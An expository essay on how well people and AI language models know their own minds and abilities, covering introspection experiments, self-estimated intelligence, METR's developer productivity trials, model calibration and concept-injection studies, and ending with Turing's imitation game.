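Adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their understanding of how things work, as Mills and Keil (2004) note in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*. For example, people who say they know how to cook pasta usually do. The illusion is therefore not just general overconfidence. One explanation, set out in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce the result. The question "How does this work?" can mean either, and it is easier to answer when it means how to operate the device.

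Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing can also expose people's illusion that they understand something unrelated. Someone who has just failed to explain a zipper may therefore become less confident that they understand can openers, without having found a gap in what they know about can openers. This complicates the usual interpretation, which is that people lower their ratings of their understanding because they discover a particular gap.

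Rozenblit and Keil asked people about devices, not minds, so applying their result to introspection requires a further inference. That inference is reasonable if people overestimate their understanding because they confuse being able to use something with being able to explain it. People use their own memories skilfully. They repeat a telephone number to remember it, or go through the alphabet to recover a name, and this could easily feel like knowing how memory works. They also can't take their memory apart to check their explanation, as they could with a zipper.

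### Better results for deliberate choices

The strongest recent evidence in favour of introspection comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much each attribute had counted and what method they had used to choose. Morris and colleagues also inferred the attributes' weights and the method from the choices themselves.

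In the fullest method, a person gives every home a value

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

where each *x* is the home's score on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight of that attribute for the person. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.695 to them, and one that scores 0.5 and 0.9 is worth 0.555, so they take the first. Someone who counts both attributes equally would take the second. Other people decide on a single attribute, or notice only which home is better on each attribute and not by how much. One choice cannot separate all these methods, but a hundred well-varied choices usually can.

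Only 40 per cent of the participants used the full method. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so a person who truthfully reported a shortcut would have looked mistaken. Morris and colleagues argue that the assumption probably misrepresented how much people know.

In the two studies of homes, the weights that people reported correlated with the weights in their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average. For films the average was 0.57. About half of those choosing homes had used a single attribute and only had to name it, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified their whole method correctly, whereas guessing would succeed one time in six. Morris and colleagues had asked 147 decision scientists and doctoral students to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

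These numbers alone would not refute Nisbett and Wilson, who allowed that people can be right by using a good theory. So Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for accurate guesses about the participant's weights and method. These observers did fairly well, but their average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants evidently knew something that could not be learned from their choices and common knowledge. They may have noticed it while choosing, or they may have already known it about themselves, for example that they hated small rooms. Morris and colleagues think such prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they do not claim to have ruled it out.

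The results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Participants saw nine attributes listed in a table and were told to pay attention to how they chose. Ericsson and Simon would expect good reports under those conditions. The shoppers had no table listing position on the counter as an attribute. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of influences that a real choice leaves implicit.

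Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and nothing that Morris and colleagues measured explained much of the difference. People who described themselves in questionnaires as insightful about their own minds were not reliably more accurate, so an examiner could not use such self-descriptions to identify the people whose introspective reports are accurate.

### Doubts about current experience

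People can be wrong about how and why they think as they do. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues in *The Unreliability of Naïve Introspection* (2008) that they are also unreliable judges of what they are experiencing now. He asks readers to picture the front of their house and then say how much of it is in view at once, how stable the image is, and whether its edges are sharp. Many people become unsure, although the image is supposedly in front of them. Thoughtful people also disagree about whether thinking is a distinct experience or whether people experience only the images and inner speech that accompany it.

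Schwitzgebel's case from vision is easier to check. If you draw a playing card without looking, hold it out to the side at arm's length, and bring it slowly inwards while keeping your eyes fixed on something straight ahead, it has to come surprisingly close to the centre before you can name it. Yet most people believe that they see a wide area clearly at any moment. He concludes that people often know the things around them better than they know their own experience of them.

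The psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who debated Eric Schwitzgebel in their joint book *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), accepts that people are bad at generalising about their inner lives but blames the questions they are asked. He gives people a beeper that sounds at random times during the day, and they note what they were experiencing just before each beep. Soon afterwards, an interviewer helps them describe that moment without suggesting what they should find. Hurlburt thinks these reports are accurate enough for science. Schwitzgebel thinks they are better than casual reports but remains wary of the details, because no independent measurement can confirm them.

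The card partly supports both men. It shows that a confident belief about vision can be false and that a minute of guided attention can correct it. But the correction depends on being able to check whether the card is the seven of clubs, and there is no similar way to check whether a thought came with an image.

### Whether self-knowledge reaches what a definition needs

We can define intelligence without a complete inventory of experience, so we don't have to settle that dispute first. The definition has to cover whatever determines whether someone solves a problem. Even given the experiments, people know fairly well what they are attending to during a task, how much weight they gave an explicitly listed attribute, and what facts and procedures they have learned.

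In Maier's room, that would let participants report the goal, the solutions they had already tried, and the moment when the pendulum occurred to them, but not how they came to think of it rather than the many other things they could have done with pliers and poles. Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition of intelligence, the power to find an adequate solution quickly in an immense space of possibilities, is about that step. Chollet's measure compares new skill with the experience and prior knowledge it took to acquire, so a person applying it by introspection would need to know which experience had helped. One of Maier's participants, a professor of psychology, said the solution came with an image of monkeys swinging from trees, and did not mention the cord that Maier had just set swinging.

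People sometimes report their methods well, as with the rented homes, but researchers know this only because they could compare the reports with a hundred choices. A definition of intelligence can use such choices directly, so it can also apply to someone who reports badly or cannot report at all.

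## How well do people judge their own abilities?

People can know how well they do something without knowing how they do it. Polanyi's cyclist cannot explain how they keep their balance but knows that they rarely fall off. The evidence that people misreport their mental processes therefore leaves open whether they know how able they are. If they did, asking them would be an easier way to measure their ability than testing them.

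To measure how well people judge their own abilities, psychologists ask them to estimate their ability, give them a test, and correlate the estimates with the scores. *How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2011) combined 154 such correlations from 41 studies of cognitive ability and found an average of 0.33. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) averaged the results of 22 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. These covered schoolwork, sport, medical skills, memory and job performance as well as intelligence. The average correlation was 0.29, and all but one of the 22 fell between 0.09 and 0.39.

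The newest and largest meta-analysis on intelligence gives nearly the same figure. Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, pooled 115 samples with 36,833 people and found a correlation of 0.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.33). They repeated the analysis in 4,980 ways, varying which studies they included and how they combined them, and 96 per cent gave a significant positive correlation. They found some signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, but correcting for this changed the average only slightly.

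The three figures agree partly because they share data. Patzl and colleagues took their pre-2011 results from Freund and Kasten, whose meta-analysis is also one of the 22 that Zell and Krizan examined. Imperfect measurement lowers the correlations somewhat, since neither a test nor a self-estimate gives the same result every time. In ten of those 22 meta-analyses, correcting for this raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35.

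### What a correlation of 0.3 means

Self-estimates account for 9 per cent of the variance in test scores, which is the square of the correlation. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so someone who predicted that everybody would score 100 would typically be off by about 15 points. Making the best possible use of self-estimates would reduce the typical error to 14.3 points.

To see what this means for one person, assume that self-estimates and scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each has a bell curve and they are related by a straight line with even scatter around it. If a person places themselves *z* standard deviations above the average self-estimate, and *r* is the correlation, the chance that their score is above average is

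*P* = Φ( *r z* / √(1 − *r*²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For *r* = 0.3 and *z* = 1 this is Φ(0.314), or about 62 per cent. A coin would be right half the time. On the IQ scale, our best guess for this person is 104.5, and about two-thirds of the people who give the same self-estimate score between 90 and 119. If we pick two people at random and bet that the one with the higher self-estimate also has the higher score, we win about 60 per cent of the time.

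A correlation also doesn't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low on average. If everyone overestimated their IQ by exactly 20 points, the correlation would still be perfect. Patzl and colleagues mention earlier findings that women underestimate their IQ by more than six points, but they found no difference between the sexes in the correlation in their own analysis. An examiner using self-estimates would need to know both how well the estimates rank people and how far off they are on average.

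### Are the least able the most mistaken?

The best-known claim about self-estimates comes from Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who tested Cornell University students on humour, logical reasoning and grammar. Their 1999 article *Unskilled and Unaware of It* reported that students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile, above 12 per cent of the participants, but placed themselves at the 62nd. The top quarter underestimated their standing. Kruger and Dunning argued that the bottom quarter overestimated themselves because they lacked the knowledge needed to recognise their mistakes. For example, someone who does not know a rule of grammar gets the question wrong and, for the same reason, cannot see that the answer is wrong.

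Critics replied that the same pattern appears even if the least able have no special problem. Suppose that self-estimates correlate with scores at 0.3 for everyone, and that everyone also rates themselves half a standard deviation too high. The bottom quarter's scores average 1.27 standard deviations below the mean. Their self-estimates will average 0.3 × (−1.27) + 0.5, which is 0.12 standard deviations above the mean, or the 55th percentile. The same calculation for each quarter gives these positions:

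| Quarter, by test score | Percentile of the average score | Percentile of the average self-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 10 | 55 |
| Second | 37 | 66 |
| Third | 63 | 72 |
| Top | 90 | 81 |

The bottom quarter appears to overestimate itself by 45 percentile points and the top quarter to underestimate itself by 9, even though the calculation treats everyone alike. Because self-estimates correlate only weakly with true position, each group's average self-estimate is pulled towards the middle. The general tendency to overrate oneself then raises all the averages, which brings the top quarter's closer to its true position and moves the bottom quarter's further away.

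If the least able people were especially bad at judging their own ability, it would show up in other ways. Their self-estimates might scatter more widely than other people's around the line relating self-estimates to test scores, or the line might flatten at the low end, where self-estimates would depend less on ability. Gilles Gignac, who later wrote the operational definition of intelligence with Szodorai, looked for both signs with Marcin Zajenkowski in 2020. They compared 929 people's self-estimates with their scores on an abstract reasoning test, found neither sign, and concluded that the effect was mostly a statistical artefact.

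Calling the pattern an artefact is slightly too strong. Some of it does come from noise in the test, because the bottom quarter includes people who had a bad day and scored below their ability. But a correlation of 0.3 also reflects a real lack of self-knowledge, and the reply only shows that people at every level may share it. On average, people with low scores do greatly overestimate how well they did, which matters when mistakes are dangerous, as in flying a plane.

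The double burden may also be real for some tasks. In *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008), Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, reported that poor performers overestimated themselves even when they had an incentive to be accurate. That doesn't decide between the explanations, since a reward cannot supply information that a person lacks. An experiment in the 1999 article provides stronger evidence. Kruger and Dunning taught some students how to solve a type of logic puzzle after they had taken a test on it. The trained students became better at telling which of their earlier answers were right, and those who had done badly lowered their opinion of their performance. Their scores on that test had not changed, so regression towards the middle cannot explain the revision. For puzzles of this kind, knowing how to find the answer helps people judge whether they have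 found it, although this need not hold for intelligence in general.

### How many people think they are above average

The half a standard deviation in the calculation was an assumption, but surveys suggest that it is close for intelligence. Patrick Heck, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (2018) asked two nationally representative samples of Americans whether they agreed with the statement "I am more intelligent than the average person", and 65 per cent did. IQ scores are distributed nearly symmetrically, so only about half of people can be above the average. If everyone rated themselves half a standard deviation too high, 69 per cent would place themselves above it. An overestimate of about 0.4 standard deviations would give 65 per cent.

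In a 1981 study, Ola Svenson asked students in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving skill with that of the other drivers in their group, and 93 per cent of the Americans and 69 per cent of the Swedes put themselves above the median. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect. Its size evidently depends on the people and the quality being judged, and for many qualities nobody can say how large the error is. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) point out that researchers can sometimes compare self-evaluations with test scores or behaviour, but that a standard is much harder to find for traits such as honesty and attractiveness.

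### Specific questions and feedback

People judge some abilities much better than others. In Zell and Krizan's synthesis, the correlation between self-rated and measured ability was highest for competence in a foreign language, at 0.63, and lowest for nonverbal skills such as telling from someone's face whether they are lying, at 0.09. With a correlation of 0.63, a person whose self-rating is one standard deviation above the mean has about a 79 per cent chance of being above average in that ability.

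Zell and Krizan attribute the difference to feedback. As the Association for Psychological Science's *You’re Not Always as Capable as You Think* summarises it, a person speaking a language finds out whether others understand them, but someone who decides that a colleague is lying may never learn the truth. Another possible reason is that language learners range from beginners to nearly fluent speakers, which makes it easier for them to place themselves correctly.

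Of the abilities that make up intelligence, people judge their numerical ability best. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* cites recent studies with correlations between 0.4 and 0.5 for numerical ability and smaller, sometimes negligible, correlations for spatial and verbal ability. Patzl and colleagues suggest that people get feedback from everyday arithmetic, for instance when someone makes a mistake splitting a restaurant bill. They also found that students judged their intelligence better than the general public did, which they thought might reflect students' experience with tests. They called this perhaps their most surprising result, since Freund and Kasten had found no such difference, and an earlier review quoted in *Gender Differences in Self-Estimated Intelligence* had found somewhat larger correlations outside student samples.

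In Zell and Krizan's data, people's self-ratings correlated more strongly with their performance when researchers asked about a specific ability, such as shooting free throws, than about a broad one, such as athleticism (an average of 0.28 against 0.18). The correlation was also higher for familiar tasks than for unfamiliar ones (0.32 against 0.26), for simple tasks than for complex ones (0.32 against 0.20), and when researchers measured performance with an objective score rather than a supervisor's or coach's judgment (0.30 against 0.22). Each comparison rests on between two and eight meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

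Taking a test does not seem to make people's estimates of their own ability much more accurate. Estimates made after a test correlated with scores at 0.29, and estimates made beforehand at 0.27. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's existing opinion of themselves affects how hard a test feels, so those with a low opinion find the same questions harder. People need to find out their results, which a test scored by someone else can provide.

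### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A trial with experienced programmers shows that people can misjudge how quickly they work, even on familiar projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developers could use AI on each task.

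The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have expected to take 76 minutes, believed afterwards that they had taken about 80, and actually taken 119. Outside experts did worse, as they predicted even larger savings: 39 per cent among economists and 38 per cent among machine-learning specialists.

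The developers were not generally bad at estimating time. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. They recorded how long each task took, but they did each one only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition. To judge the effect of AI, they had to imagine that missing time, much as the shoppers in the stocking experiment would have had to imagine choosing from a different arrangement. The researchers could compare the two groups of tasks because they had assigned them at random. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that Nate Rush told IBM's newsletter the study does not fully explain the gap between perception and result.

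Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI slows programmers down in general. These developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and old, and the tools have since improved. In a post about communicating its research, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

From August 2025, METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, but had trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes this second trial, which had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less,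 with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than these figures, which it calls very weak evidence of its size.

The second trial makes it likely that developers who now say AI speeds them up are right about the direction, though not necessarily about the amount. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. On two or more questions, seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in the value of their work. METR could inspect public output from two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's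 own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have corrected for a known error, overcorrected for it, or had different work.

Employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have given much higher figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the preceding year, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate. These numbers measure different things, since a researcher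 who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, both for this reason and because staff had put little effort into their answers.

### Answers to different questions

Self-estimates also depend on how people interpret the question. In METR's survey, workers who said they were three times as fast put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers can be true. For example, someone may use AI to build a chart in an hour that would have taken a day, but that they wouldn't have bothered to make without AI. If the survey had asked only how much more "productive" they were, some workers would have answered about speed and others about value, and researchers couldn't have told the two kinds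 of answer apart.

"Intelligent" and "able" are at least as vague as "productive". Zell and Krizan note that people can define athleticism by the sports they are good at and play down the others. Researchers have not agreed on a meaning either. Patzl and colleagues report that several studies compared scores on standard intelligence tests with self-ratings based on a much broader and disputed idea of intelligence. That idea includes, for example, "naturalistic" intelligence, which no standardized test measures. A gardener who rates her intelligence highly on that basis may be right and still lower the correlation between self-ratings and test scores.

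A simple model shows how much such differences could explain. Suppose that intelligence covers reasoning, vocabulary and spatial skill, that any two of these correlate at 0.4, and that everyone knows exactly where they stand on each. If everyone takes "intelligence" to mean whichever of the three they are best at, 78 per cent will say they are above average, compared with 65 per cent in the American surveys, and each will be right by their own definition. The better-than-average effect can therefore arise even if nobody is vain or mistaken about any particular skill.

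The weak correlation is harder to explain by differences in what people mean by intelligence. In the same model, self-estimates would still correlate with the total score at about 0.90, because people who are good at one of the three skills tend to be good at the others. For differences of meaning alone to lower the correlation to 0.3, the tested abilities would have to make up only 9 per cent of the variance in what people mean by intelligence, with the rest coming from qualities unrelated to the test. That seems too little, and the correlation stays modest even when researchers ask about specific abilities, which people have less room to define in their own way. So there must also be a good deal that people don't know about how able they are.

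The available data cannot separate the two causes, because a self-rating does not show which definition the person had in mind. To separate them, a researcher would have to show people the tasks and the scoring rule before asking them to predict their scores. Any remaining error would come from people misjudging their ability rather than from defining intelligence differently, but the researcher would already have given them an operational definition.

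## Can AI systems report their own abilities?

Researchers can easily show a language model the tasks and the scoring rule, then ask it to predict its score, and repeat this thousands of times. Accurate predictions would save a lot of testing. For example, a user could ask a model whether it can fix each bug in a program, and give it only the ones it says it can fix.

A model's predictions about its own abilities need an outside check because it learned to describe abilities from text that people wrote, mostly about people. Any of that text about language models describes earlier ones, so a model asked whether it can multiply two nine-digit numbers may repeat what people wrote about earlier models. Developers can also train a model on statements about itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model might correctly call itself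 "a transformer-based language model" because it learned to in training, without examining anything inside itself.

A model's stated confidence could therefore match how often it is right, and its forecasts could identify the tasks it will complete, even if neither depends on its internal states. The match between confidence and accuracy, the success of the forecasts, and the dependence on internal states each need a separate test.

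### Stated confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it gets 80 per cent of answers right when it states 80 per cent confidence, and likewise at other levels. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. But *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, describes later work suggesting that models' stated confidence imitates the language of their training text rather than reflecting real uncertainty.

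A more recent test comes from ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private so that no model could have trained on them, and asked 15 models for an answer and a probability that it was right. They scored the probabilities with the Brier score,

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

where *p*ᵢ is the stated probability for question *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25 per cent scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026, scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and the worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is newer than several models that beat it.

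A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. However, the Brier score also improves when more answers are right, and the volunteer got fewer right than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was right 82.7 per cent of the time and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7 per cent confidence for every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5 per cent of the time and would have scored 0.208 by the same method. The volunteer's confidence therefore did more to separate right answers from wrong ones, though one person is a weak baseline.

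If a model's confidence is too high but still informative, a tester can correct it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence in four models differed from accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average. A correction fitted to questions with known answers reduced this gap to at most about 3 points. A model that always stated its overall accuracy would also have no gap, so the correction alone does not show that the confidence was informative. However, stated confidence helped predict which questions the models would decline to answer.

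Some models' stated confidence is of little use, even to a tester who tries to correct it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state nearly maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A model may contain better information about its accuracy than it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity that tracks accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the pattern behind the stated confidence. A researcher can therefore judge the model's answers better by reading the first pattern than by relying on the confidence it states.

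### Forecasting success before starting

Someone deciding whether to give a model a task needs to know how confident it is before it produces an answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed models 1,140 short Python tasks and asked how likely they were to solve each one, warning that a failure would be very costly. The models attempted the tasks separately from these forecasts. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before giving its forecast.

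Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could predict to some extent which tasks they would solve. AUROC measures this ability. It is the chance that a model forecast a higher probability of success for a randomly chosen task it solved than for a randomly chosen task it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1. Newer and larger models were generally no better on this measure, although Claude models improved from one version to the next.

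In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned a dollar, a failure cost a dollar, and the model could decline. The model had a 50 per cent chance of being able to do any given task, so if it had accepted only the tasks it could do, it would have earned 50 cents per contract offered, on average. The models saw the results of their earlier contracts, but all of them kept predicting success rates above 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts and earned about nothing. By the fifth contract Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, which raised its profits, but it was no better at telling which tasks it could do. It had become more cautious in general, much as people who fail to explain how a zipper works become less sure that they can explain a can opener.

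AI systems make larger errors in judging their own abilities when tasks are longer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which three models attempted 100 difficult changes to real software. For each task, a separate copy of the same model read the code, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance of success. Another copy reviewed the finished work, and a third reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs.

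| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Average forecast before (%) | Average estimate on review (%) | Average estimate when looking for bugs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 61 | 47 |

The AUROC of the forecasts was 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 respectively, and with only 100 tasks the first of these could be as low as 0.50, which is chance level. Seeing the finished work did not improve the forecasts and may have made them worse. In one case, a copy gave a task a 45 per cent chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. Another copy, which saw the resulting code, put the chance at 82 per cent because the code looked sound, but the code failed.

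Newer models have been tested on forecasting how long they will take, rather than whether they will succeed. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three 2026 models how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed the models. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

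Even an accurate forecast may reflect knowledge of the task rather than of oneself, since anyone can predict that more examinees will fail a hard question than an easy one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates these two kinds of knowledge using small Qwen models in a simulated household. Within the first few steps, the models' confidence distinguished tasks they usually completed from tasks they usually failed, with an AUROC of about 0.83. But when the same model attempted the same task several times, its confidence at the first step did not reliably distinguish the successful attempts from the failures (0.53 and 0.40 for two models). The models' confidence seems to have reflected how hard a task was, but not whether a particular attempt would fail.

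Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found something similar when they asked models how long a finished task had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by 7 per cent. Without the timestamps and other time cues in its record of the work, it was off by a factor of more than five. The accurate answers depended on evidence anyone could have read in the same record.

### Inserting a concept

An experimenter can test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, did this with the company's Claude models. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference roughly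 represents the word's concept. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the difference to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before the word for the concept appeared in its answer, and then identified the concept. If the word had come first, the model could have noticed the concept by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they had not just made it more agreeable.

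The ability was fragile. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed. He also warns that the model's descriptions of how an injected thought felt may be made up.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models were noticing something odd without recognizing it as a change to their activations. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models could also answer that they had been manipulated through the prompt, they could not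 reliably distinguish this from a change to their activations.

General oddness can't explain everything, however. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected nine concepts into a Qwen model, and its answers carried 1.05 of the 3.17 bits of information needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly. By default the model almost always denied an injection, but after it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while its false-alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier.

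### What an outside observer could do as well

Researchers also disagree about what would count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a lightweight definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In the paper's example, a model writes a sentence about elephants, judges how unusual the sentence is, and correctly infers its own temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words.

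Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too broad. Someone who reads their temperature off a thermometer can correctly say whether they have a fever, but not by introspection. Song and colleagues require privileged access, meaning that the system learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same or less computation. They asked four models to write factual or crazy sentences at various sampling temperatures. The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence.

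Morris and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in people by paying observers to guess how someone else had chosen a home. Felix Binder and colleagues had already tried it on language models in 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and that it did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. This suggests some privileged access, at least after special training. An experiment on grammar found the opposite. Models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this experiment covered 21 models and that the researchers attributed the apparent self-knowledge to similarity between models.

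Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access isn't enough. A simple alarm that goes off whenever a model's activity exceeds some level would detect many injections, but it would not represent the activity as the model's own. They want evidence of a separate process in which the model represents its own states. That demand is reasonable if the question is whether models introspect as people supposedly do. Song and colleagues' criterion is more useful for judging ability because a tester can apply it by comparing two sets of predictions.

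Whether a model knows more about itself than an observer does depends on what the observer can see. Someone who reads only the prompt and the answer cannot know that Lindsey has injected the concept "dust" into the model's activations, so the model has an advantage if it notices the injection. An observer who can also read the activations might detect such injections more often than the model, which notices them about one time in five. Anyone claiming that a model has privileged access therefore has to state which data and how much computation the observer had.

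### Using self-reports in a definition

In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro forecast 99 per cent success but solved the fewest tasks. A definition of intelligence based on self-reports would have ranked it first. Even if a model had privileged access to its own abilities, a test would still be needed, because only a measured result can show that the model's report is more accurate than an observer's. A self-report that passed would be a quicker gauge of ability than testing, within the range where someone had checked it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's poor calibration suggests that each new model would need a new check.

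A tester can still score self-reports as one more behaviour. McCarthy and Hayes required an intelligent entity to know whether it can work something out alone or has to ask, and the contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered test part of that requirement. The model earns money by accepting only the tasks it can do. The score doesn't depend on whether the model introspects or has learned which tasks are hard, and a system that cannot describe itself could take the same test by pressing one of two buttons to accept or decline each task.

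## Can outward behaviour alone define intelligence?

Scoring accepted and declined tasks measures only what a system does, and some researchers would define intelligence by behaviour alone. McCarthy and Hayes found such definitions vague because nobody could list the behaviour that intelligence requires. Nearly twenty years earlier, the British mathematician Alan Turing had found a way to avoid needing such a list.

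Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from the question "Can machines think?" He thought it would be absurd to answer it by looking at how people ordinarily use the words, since the answer would then depend on an opinion poll. He replaced it with a question about a three-player game. An interrogator sends questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. They type their answers so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can write the same thing. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

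In what most people now call the Turing test, an interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. The interrogator may ask about anything and judges the answers, so nobody needs to list intelligent behaviours in advance.

Turing meant passing the imitation game to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary. He saw that the game is unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once, even though he can think, because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. Likewise, a machine might think, but so differently from us that it fails. Turing replied that this objection does not matter if a machine can play the game well anyway.

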